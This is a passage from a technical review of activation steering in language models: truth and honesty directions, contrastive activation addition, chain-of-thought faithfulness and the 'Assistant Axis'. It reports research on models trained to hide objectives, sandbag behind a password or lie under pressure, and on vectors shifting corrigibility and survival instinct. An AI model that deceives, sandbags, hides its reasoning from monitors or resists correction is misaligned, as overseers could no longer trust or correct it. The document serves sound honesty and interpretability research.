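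Part of the gap between the methods may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. For the difference in means δ, the scaled vector is δ itself. For logistic regression weights w, it has length ‖δ‖ cos(w, δ), so it gets shorter as w tilts away from δ. At a cosine of 0.3, it is 30% as long as δ. A comparison at equal length would show how much of δ's advantage comes from its direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage was much smaller and sometimes reversed.

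In the larger model, patching located information about the whole statement at the full stop for statements about cities, but not for statements about Spanish words. Changing activations at the end of the latter still had effects close to 1. An added vector may therefore control the answer from a position where the model doesn't normally represent whether the statement is true.

### Why a direction from likely text also worked

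The last row of the table comes from the control set described earlier, whose texts end with either a likely or an unlikely token and state no particular fact. The difference in means for this set had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark call this a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. But it did better than the direction from both kinds of number comparison, and in the larger model its effect on false statements (0.68) exceeded that of three of the four truth directions. The corresponding probes classified true and false statements poorly, and Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unanswered questions.

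They suggest that this may be due to the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability among the Spanish statements. The model might treat more probable statements as more likely to be true, in which case a vector that represents high probability would produce the answer "TRUE". The two directions may also overlap. False translations and texts with an unlikely last token both end with a word that doesn't fit, so both averages could include a signal that something is wrong.

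Negated Spanish statements would help decide between these accounts. Most of the unsurprising ones are false, so a model that labels negated statements correctly can't be treating lack of surprise as a sign of truth. In such a model, a truth direction should still produce "TRUE", but a direction for lack of surprise alone should not. The interventions in the table, which all use plain Spanish statements, show that the city direction contains something that affects judgements of truth, but they don't show whether that something is truth.

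### Inference-Time Intervention

A few months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had tried to make models give more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which has 817 questions with several true and false answers each. They worked on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each add a vector of their own to the residual stream. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe to tell true from false answers. Many heads were no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3%. They selected the 48 best and added to each one's output, for every token the model generated,

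α σ θ

where θ is the direction of length 1 from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength. The questions used to find the directions and those used for the test were separate.

A model can avoid all falsehoods on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so Li and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Dividing this product by the truthful share gives the informative share, which is a rough check on whether a model avoids falsehoods by declining to answer. The table shows the results in per cent.

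| Model and intervention | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 |
| with a random direction | 32.3 | 31.2 | 97 |
| with the probe's weights | 36.3 | 34.8 | 96 |
| with the difference in means | 45.1 | 42.3 | 94 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 |
| with the difference in means | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 |
| with the difference in means | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 |

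Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Truthfulness doubled in Alpaca while nearly all answers remained informative, so refusals to comment, which count as truthful, don't explain that gain, though they explain part of the gain in Vicuna. A variant that changed the same number of individual values, chosen across all heads, raised LLaMA's truthful share to 55.3%, more than the main method did, but only about 71% of the answers were informative. In general, as the strength of the change increased, refusals became more common, and the combined score rose and then fell.

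The multiple-choice scores are harder to explain. In this test, the model gets a question right if it gives a true answer a higher probability than every false one. In a run with only 5% of the questions as data, the intervention raised the truthful share of LLaMA's written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. With more data, multiple-choice accuracy reached 28.8%. If the vector simply made the model prefer truths to falsehoods, this accuracy should have risen more. The intervention may instead have moved the model towards answers that weren't on the list, such as vague or qualified ones. A statement like "it depends on the person" can count as both true and informative, so the informative share is a better measure of refusals than of hedging.

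The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Cross-entropy, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 2.16 to 2.41 in LLaMA and from 2.63 to 3.36 in Vicuna. Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other datasets, where LLaMA had to rank candidate answers. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. It also rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, but there the model chose between a true answer and a deliberately plausible false one, so guessing would give 50% and added noise could produce a similar change. Noise can't explain the other two gains, which suggest that the directions are useful beyond TruthfulQA.

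### The honesty experiments of Zou and colleagues

Zou and colleagues found a direction for honesty by comparing instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, rather than true answers with false ones. The direction distinguished the two kinds of instruction on new examples with over 90% accuracy. After they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the direction made a model tell the truth despite instructions to lie.

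The direction came from activations on general instruction data under the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and used no TruthfulQA questions. Adding it raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

A second method did much better, with 47.9% and 54.0%. It runs each test question under both prompts and adds the difference between the resulting activations, so each question gets its own vector. This takes more than three times as much compute. Most of the gain depended on information about the particular question, which an average over other prompts can't contain, so the best-known figures from this work are not evidence for a single honesty direction.

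Zou and colleagues conclude that the models had been dishonest, since probes found the correct answer more often than the models chose it. But multiple-choice scoring compares how probable the answers are as text, and a misconception can be probable because many people repeat it. A low score may reflect imitation of what people write rather than anything resembling lying. Raising the score with an honesty vector doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the vector could also work by making the models imitate more careful writers.

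The direction's behaviour as a detector also supports a broader reading. It responded both to lies and to phrases in which the model only discussed the consequences of lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion". A vector that represents both dishonesty and the topic of dishonesty will change both. In a separate comparison of directions for how pleasant a scenario is, the logistic regression direction gave the most accurate predictions but hardly changed the text, while the difference in means did well at prediction, steering and removal. This agrees with the results for LLaMA-2-13B, though it concerns a different property.

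### Several truth directions, or several ways to say "Yes"

Li and colleagues found that a second probe, forced to be perpendicular to the first, could still distinguish true from false answers better than chance. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether several perpendicular directions can also control a model's answers. They searched for a cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors with nonnegative weights. Every vector in the cone should have the same effect.

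Yu and colleagues optimised the vectors, rather than averaging activations, to meet three conditions as closely as possible. Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes" when asked whether the statement is accurate, projecting the vector out for a true statement should make it answer "No", and neither change should affect how the model continues unrelated instructions. The statements concerned cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and the models were Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong.

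This share was 100% in Qwen 7B and at least 97% in Gemma 9B for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma 2B it was 100% for one and two dimensions but fell to 27% for five. In Qwen 3B it fell from 98.6% for one dimension to 45% for two. Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions causally mediate truth in Qwen 7B and Gemma 9B.

The design can't distinguish a truth direction from one that only makes the answer "Yes" more likely, because the researchers excluded all other answers, and "Yes" was correct for every true statement and wrong for every false one. A "Yes" direction would therefore meet the first two conditions. The effective layers were about 60 to 75% of the way through the models, and the effective position was the last token of the prompt, where one would expect the model to be computing its answer. Bürger and colleagues found their truth directions earlier, less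 than 40% of the way through Llama 3 8B. A simple test would be to ask "Is this statement false?" A truth direction should then produce "No" for statements it makes the model treat as true, while a "Yes" direction should still produce "Yes".

Even if the vectors affect judgements of truth, the model need not have five separate representations of truth. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when the first coordinate of an activation is positive, and true and false statements are at (1, 10) and (−1, 10), where the 10 is an offset shared by all statements. Adding 2v to the false statement, with v = (0.6, 0.8), gives (0.2, 11.6), so the answer becomes "Yes". Projecting v out of the true statement gives (−4.16, 3.12), so the answer becomes "No". The vector passes both tests although its larger component is along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. In a space with thousands of dimensions,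 several perpendicular vectors can all pass both tests this way. The third condition limits such cases, because removing a shared offset would tend to disturb unrelated text as well, but it doesn't exclude them.

The answer-token explanation is less convincing for Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Their directions came from statements without a question or labels, and they changed the activations at the end of the statement, not at the end of the prompt.

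### Models with a reason to lie

Tests of common misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, make it easy to confuse honesty with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by measuring whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which makes it a better test of an honesty direction. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models in five settings, one of which was part of MASK. One model had learned to hide an objective, another to deny following a coded instruction, and a third to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the other two settings, an ordinary Claude model lied because of its prompt. Training on general examples of honest answers raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt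 raised it to 65%. Steering also increased honesty, but by a smaller amount.

Wang and colleagues defined their honesty vector as the difference between the activations of two replies, one in which the model admitted to harmful goals in its system prompt and one in which it denied them. Their weak result is therefore limited evidence about averages over many varied prompts, and they warn that steering might do better with more development. Steering also made the models worse at identifying their own lies, lowering their average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.54, which is close to chance. This suggests that the vector did not strengthen the models' grasp of what is true.

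Adding random noise to the activations generally didn't increase honesty, but it worked extremely well for the model with the password. Noise contains no information about honesty, so it must have disrupted the trained habit of giving bad answers. An honesty vector can also work by disrupting that habit. Comparisons with noise or random vectors have to use the same model, because the random directions that had almost no effect on LLaMA's TruthfulQA answers don't rule out disruption in other models.

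A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may have no consistent belief about it. *Did you lie?* reports that many models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier successes and failures on these models are hard to interpret. If such a model starts giving true answers after steering, the vector may have undone its training without making it more honest.

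Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided some of this by using models whose developers had trained them to censor. Two Qwen3 models often make false claims about topics such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they know the facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and selected the 100 that one of the two models answered least accurately. They tested on 90 of these, using a list of more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. For each reply, they recorded whether the model refused, which facts it mentioned and which it contradicted. These measures distinguish honesty from caution, because a more cautious model would contradict fewer facts but also mention fewer.

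For steering, they used the difference in means of activations from general data on truthfulness, and tuned the layer and strength on ten other questions. A single pair of replies, like that of Wang and colleagues, worked about as well, so averaging over more data brought no clear benefit. Steering was less reliable than giving the model examples of truthful answers, training it on honest replies, or having it continue plain text without the usual chat format. None of the methods eliminated false statements. Steering's modest result could reflect the difference between truth and honesty as much as a weakness of the method, because the direction came from data on whether statements are true, while the goal was to get these models to stop withholding what they know.

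### The honesty-steering experiment of July 2026

A July 2026 experiment on Llama-3.3-70B gave a more favourable result for steering. The researchers attributed earlier failures to poor contrast data and a poor choice of layer. They wrote 50 scenarios, had the model respond to each under a benign and a malicious system prompt, and averaged the activations over each response. They then used logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to separate the two groups, and scaled the resulting vector by the distance between the group averages along it. This direction was not a difference in means, though a strong penalty can make the two similar.

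They compared three ways of applying it at layer 26 of 80. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves them to a fixed point on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary. The table shows the results. It also includes a check on general quality, in which a judge compared the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

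| Method | Honesty on MASK | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Move to a fixed point | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5% | about 42% |

Reflection thus achieved most of the gain in honesty with a small part of the downside. The same direction also worked in situations unlike those used to derive it. In the game Among Us, where impostors have to deceive the other players, steering the impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed point and to 80% with reflection. Investigators looking for hidden behaviours in specially trained models found them in 83 to 91% of cases with steering, compared with 42 to 44% without it. In a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, steering raised honesty on MASK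 from 46% to 79%.

These results show that honesty steering can have a strong effect, but they do not establish that the direction represents honesty. The researchers attribute the change in Among Us to honesty and not to worse play. This is doubtful for the 95% figure, because moving tokens to a fixed point also ruined most of the model's ordinary answers. The 80% figure from reflection is better evidence. An increase on MASK could include evasive replies if these count as not lying, so the share of openly truthful replies would be more informative than the share without lies.

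More fundamentally, the direction may represent a general difference between good and bad conduct rather than honesty alone, because its prompts contrasted benign with malicious instructions. Steering the misaligned model towards honesty lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21 and 24%. This fits that reading, although making a model more honest might itself improve its other behaviour. Activations from ordinary tasks also lay near the classifier's boundary or on its dishonest side, where a measure of honesty alone should not place honest replies to harmless requests.

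### From better answers to a representation of truth

Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to make the model call false statements true, and thus give wrong answers, whereas Li and colleagues added one to make the model give right answers. If a vector means "this statement is true", adding it while the model writes a falsehood might only make the model more confident in that falsehood. To produce true answers, the vector has to affect which statements the model makes, and a vector that does this is closer to honesty or carefulness than to truth. Success in one experiment is therefore weak evidence for the interpretation of the other.

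For the same reason, a rise in truthful answers isn't enough to identify the property. Caution, honesty and a preference for sober, encyclopaedic prose would all raise a score on TruthfulQA, but their other effects should differ. Caution should also make the model answer fewer easy questions correctly, and a preference for encyclopaedic prose should change text that involves no lying. An honesty vector should make a model that lies under pressure give the answer it gives without pressure, even when that answer is wrong. If steering instead corrected errors that the model makes consistently and without any incentive to lie, it would be changing accuracy or the style of the answer rather than honesty.

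## Evidence from repeated trials across behaviours

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), corrigibility and a model's stated wish to stay switched on can't be checked against facts the way an answer about geography can. Researchers instead measure how strongly a model favours the answer that shows the behaviour, with and without steering. Perez and colleagues (2022) published question sets for more than 100 behaviours and attitudes, many of them written by a language model. Researchers can use these sets to repeat the same procedure across dozens of behaviours and see how often it fails.

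### Contrastive activation addition

Most of these trials use contrastive activation addition, a five-step procedure that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

1. Take a question with two answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, the question might be whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as (A) and "no" as (B).
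2. Run the model on the question twice, once with the letter A filled in as its answer and once with B.
3. Record the residual stream at the letter in both runs. Subtract the activation for the other answer from the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour.
4. Average these differences over hundreds of questions.
5. While the model responds to a new prompt, add a multiple of the average at every token after the prompt. A negative multiple should suppress the behaviour.

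The two inputs in a pair differ only in one letter, so the topic and wording cancel when their activations are subtracted. The letter has no meaning of its own, so the model has to work out which option it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations and found that they always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

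The direction can also include the effect of the answer letter. Let f be the contribution of the behaviour and ℓ the difference between an activation at "A" and one at "B". If these add, a pair's difference is f + ℓ when (A) shows the behaviour and f − ℓ when (B) does. If each letter shows the behaviour in half of the questions, the ℓ terms cancel and the average is f, although each pair's difference still contains ℓ.

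Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, using 50 new questions for each. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector once raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For survival instinct, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. System prompts also changed these probabilities, and for most behaviours adding or subtracting the vector had a further effect.

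GPT-4 rated the models' free-text answers to open questions, and all seven vectors changed the ratings in the intended direction. For instance, when a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Sycophancy steering worked in free text but not on the larger model's multiple-choice questions, although the vector came from multiple-choice questions. Larger multiples of the vectors made the text worse.

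Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on the same 50 questions they used for testing, which may have inflated the results somewhat. The bias is probably small, because the effects peaked at similar layers for all behaviours. Arditi and colleagues also linked refusal of harmful requests to a difference-in-means direction.

### Inputs that respond in reverse

An average over 50 questions does not show whether steering worked on each of them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore looked at individual questions. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and chose the layer on questions outside the test set. For each question, they measured

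m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and m is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. The slope measures how well steering works. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely for that question.

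Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In datasets where steering worked well, such as one on corrigibility, most slopes were close to a single positive value. In many of the datasets where steering worked less well, such as one on myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), the slopes formed two clusters, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

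The answer letters are part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues chose at random which letter stood for the behaviour, but steering still worked better towards one letter than the other. That letter was B in the corrigibility dataset and A in one on self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

Averaging can hide such a preference. Suppose that adding a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour, and also raises the logit of "B" relative to "A" by 2. Then m rises by 3 on questions where (B) shows the behaviour and falls by 1 on questions where (A) does. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average effect is 1, the same as for a vector that raises m by 1 on every question.

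The trials show that this problem can persist even when the letters are balanced. One possible reason is that ℓ differs in length between the two halves of the data, so it doesn't cancel completely. Correcting for a model's general bias towards "B" doesn't help either, because subtracting a constant from the logit of "B" lowers it equally with and without steering and leaves the slope unchanged. The letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

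The share of reversed questions counts a question whose m fell by 0.01 the same as one whose answer changed. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably reverse about half of the questions, so a share near 50% may only mean that the vector is unrelated. The two clusters are better evidence of a systematic problem, because an unrelated vector would more likely produce a single cluster around zero.

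Tan and colleagues also took vectors computed from neutral prompts and applied them in conversations where the user or the system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting mostly worked in the new ones, though less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

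The datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. This could be because some behaviours lack a single direction or combine several behaviours under one name, or because both models were given the same questions. Many of the questions measure only stated preferences. In a dataset on manipulating people, for example, the model has to say whether it would make a certain statement about its own motives, and it never has an opportunity to manipulate anyone.

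### Two sets of differences with the same mean

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether one can predict from the activations which behaviours will be hard to steer. They repeated contrastive activation addition on 36 of the datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. In most experiments, they added the vector with a multiplier of 1. The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

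The mean of a set of differences does not reveal how much they vary. In the following invented example, the consistent and the scattered sets both have the mean (2, 0). To get an effect for each question, assume that it responds to the added vector in proportion to the dot product with its own difference. (This is a simplification, since real models need not respond this way.)

| Set | Differences | Average cosine with the mean | Effects of adding the mean | Average effect |
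|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (3, 1), (1, −1), (3, −1), (1, 1) | 0.83 | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 4 |
| Scattered | (6, 1), (−2, −1), (6, −1), (−2, 1) | 0.05 | 12, −4, 12, −4 | 4 |

The two sets give the same steering vector and the same average effect, but steering has the reverse effect on half of the questions in the scattered set. The average cosine distinguishes the sets, and Braun and colleagues used it to measure agreement. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer reversed questions.

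Their other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. They projected all activations onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projections in the two groups, and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1, and for normal distributions a random positive activation would score above a random negative one only 76% of the time. Datasets with a higher d′ were also easier to steer. This makes sense, because adding the difference in means moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, and if the groups are compact, most other activations also end up among the positive ones.

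In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, Braun (2025) also measured separation along the directions found by linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. The groups hardly overlapped along these directions, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is expected because each dataset supplied fewer activations (1,000) than an activation has coordinates (4,096). Finding some direction that separates the groups is therefore weak evidence that steering will work.

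The link between agreement and effect size is partly arithmetic. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their mean is shorter, and a shorter vector has less effect whatever its direction. In the thesis, individual differences were typically about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences in a set were equally long, their average cosine with the mean would be the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. Vector length is a less likely explanation for the reversed questions, because shortening a vector shrinks its effect but doesn't reverse it, as long as the effect is roughly proportional to the length.

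A vector can have a large average effect and still shift the answers to some questions in the wrong direction. Even in the six most steerable datasets, this happened for 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions, depending on the format of the prompts used to build the vector. The average rise in m in these datasets was between 2.12 and 3.15, and a rise of 2.12 makes the odds of the matching answer about eight times as high.

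### How the prompt format changes the direction

If the original prompts caused the unreliable steering, better prompts should make it more reliable. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats, which combined up to three elements: a filled-in answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When the prompt had no filled-in letter, they recorded activations at its last token, just before the model answers. The test questions always had the same format.

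For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Similarity was highest between formats that shared most of their elements. Low similarity is expected when only one of the two formats has the answer letter filled in, because the activations are taken after the answer in that format and before it in the other. Vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average, and no format was clearly better than the rest. Datasets that were hard to steer with one format were mostly hard to steer with the others.

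Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour and that better training data can't remove it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because all seven formats used the same questions. If those questions are ambiguous or mix several behaviours, changing the format around them won't help. Average effects on whole datasets correlated strongly between formats, but effects on single questions correlated much less, and those from the format with only worked examples often correlated negatively with those from the other formats. This suggests that which questions respond in reverse depends partly on the prompts used to compute the vector.

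Instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more closely, but the vectors did not steer better, so agreement has limits as a predictor. With an instruction and no filled-in letter, the average of 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average of all pairs in most datasets, while the original format usually needed 100 pairs to exceed 0.9. Steering probably did not improve because an instruction adds the same contrast to every pair, which makes the differences more alike whether or not this contrast affects the model's answers.

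Disagreement can be harmless for a similar reason. The differences (2, 6) and (2, −6) again have the mean (2, 0), and their average cosine with it is only 0.32. But both have a positive dot product with the mean, so neither question gets a reversed response under the simple rule above. The term ℓ for the answer letter could produce this pattern, because it is added in half of the differences and subtracted in the other half. Average cosines are therefore more useful for comparing datasets that share a format than for comparing formats.

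Braun acknowledges that the evidence for both predictors is correlational and comes from a single model from 2023. Agreement and successful steering may both result from a coherent representation of the behaviour. If so, changing the prompts to raise agreement would not improve steering.

### Steering for faithful chains of thought

More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can monitor a model by reading this chain of thought, but only if it is faithful, meaning it discloses what influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it mentioned the cue. This measure is convenient but not strict,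 since a model can mention a cue that had no influence on its answer.

The July 2026 study covers Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. The main vector was the average activation over responses that mentioned the cue minus the average over responses that didn't. A second vector was also a difference in means, but from responses written to a template. The researchers trained two more vectors by gradient descent to make suitable responses more likely. They scaled all vectors to the same length before adding them.

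Gemma-3 12B was the only model in which steering reliably raised the rate of mentioning the cue. The table shows its results for the professor cue on three question sets. Hidden use is the share of responses that did not mention the cue, among those that chose the option the cue pointed to.

| Questions | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
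| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |

On GPQA, almost as many responses changed in the wrong direction as in the right one. The wrong changes may be random, unlike the systematic reversals reported by Tan and colleagues, because any disturbance can change the course of a long chain of thought. A test with random vectors of the same length would show how many responses change for this reason alone. Random changes can't account for the gain on MMLU, where few responses changed in the wrong direction.

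Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that steering also made the models rely more on the cue, which would have given them more to mention. In Gemma-3 12B, the share of answers that matched the professor's suggestion rose only from 32% to 35% on MMLU and fell from 66% to 62% on GPQA. On GPQA, however, hidden use hardly changed, so most of the new mentions were in responses that had not followed the cue. In those responses, the vector may have made the model more likely to comment on hints in general rather than disclose its reasons.

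The effect depended mostly on the setting in which Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector, and much less on the setting in which they built it. A vector built from one set of questions or one cue worked about as well in another setting as the vector built for that setting. Tan and colleagues also found that steerability is largely a property of the dataset. However, the layer also differed between settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the setting. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer using probes that fitted their training data perfectly but did only slightly better than chance on new GPQA questions.

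In all three models, the differences in means were almost perpendicular to the vectors from gradient descent, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. The four methods still had similar effects in Gemma-3 12B. However, the cosines are from GPQA with the professor cue, where the effects were small and uncertain, while the large and closely matching effects, between 24 and 28 points, were on MMLU. This weakens the evidence that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects.

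Still, perpendicular vectors with similar effects are not unusual. Yu and colleagues found them in their cones for judgements of truth, and Braun and colleagues found that different prompt formats gave nearly perpendicular vectors with similar average effects. Agreement among the differences within one dataset may therefore help predict reliability, even though the cosine between two finished vectors does not.

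Similar directions did not guarantee an effect either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the three collections had cosines between 0.33 and 0.46, while two random directions would rarely exceed 0.05. But steering with these vectors had almost no effect on BBH or MMLU. The vectors from templates were even more similar. In a middle layer, those for the four cues had an average cosine of 0.88 in both Gemma models, but steering worked only in the larger one. The researchers measured these cosines at a common layer in each model and steered at others, so the smaller model might have responded to steering at that middle layer.

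## Evidence from mapping character traits

To find directions for roles and dispositions, researchers usually compute the difference in means from whole responses. A model can show sycophancy in a single multiple-choice answer, but the manner of a jester or a patient teacher shows only over a whole response. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) first average over the tokens of each response, so that a 500-token answer counts no more than a 50-token one.

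The baseline is harder to choose for a character than for truth. A true statement has false counterparts, but one could compare a jester with a serious person, with the average of many characters, or with the model's usual persona, and each comparison gives a different direction.

### The assistant among other characters

Chat models normally respond as a helpful assistant, a character that developers train into the model after it has learned to predict text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated where this default lies among the characters a model can play. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role and model. A judge model sorted the responses into full performances, partial ones in which the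 model still identified as an AI, and failures. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately, producing between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. For the default assistant, they averaged activations from responses to the same questions under neutral system prompts or none.

They then subtracted the mean of all role vectors from each one and computed the principal components of the results. The first component was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. Bards, tricksters and ghosts lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default assistant's projection was 3% of the roles' range from one end of the first component, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. The main difference among the characters thus seems to be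 how much they resemble the default assistant.

The design may have contributed to this result, because partial performances are by definition more assistant-like than full ones, and including both adds variation along this axis. The choice of characters matters too. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 directions, each built from a pair of opposed traits. The first component of these directions, with 37% of the variance, concerned competence and precision, and the second, with 22%, concerned warmth. However, Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and again found an axis with assistant-like qualities, such as methodical and calm, at one end. Traits at the other end included flippant and bitter.

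The first component might not track the assistant in every model, so the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles. In the middle layer, the axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71, which puts them less than 45 degrees apart. The two directions worked about equally well for changing the models' behaviour.

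### Steering towards and away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues first tested whether steering away from the assistant makes a model identify as the character it is playing. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually adopted while still calling themselves AI systems. Before steering, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when playing a debugger. After steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen mostly invented human identities, Gemma more often invented non-human ones, and Llama invented both equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, particularly in Llama and Gemma.

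Steering towards the assistant was more useful because it substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers. The researchers tested it on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with less than 5% for the harmful questions alone. When steering prevented a harmful answer, the model usually gave a harmless one instead of refusing. For example, Llama proposed vandalism and cyber attacks in the role of an eco-extremist, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

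The axis also affects models that have had no assistant training. The researchers took it from the trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the corresponding base models, which only continue text. Given the opening "My job is to", the base models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a religious purpose. Given "I would describe myself as", they more often continued with words like "friendly" and "helpful". This suggests that assistant training builds on helpful human characters the base model already represents.

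A second comparison gives weaker support. Base Gemma had nearly the same principal components as the trained version, but its activations came from responses that the trained version had generated, so some of the similarity could come from the text.

### Persona drift

A model may also leave its usual character without being told to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another language model as the user, and projected the average activation of each reply onto the axis. Conversations about coding and writing stayed close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved well away from it in all three models and with three different simulated users.

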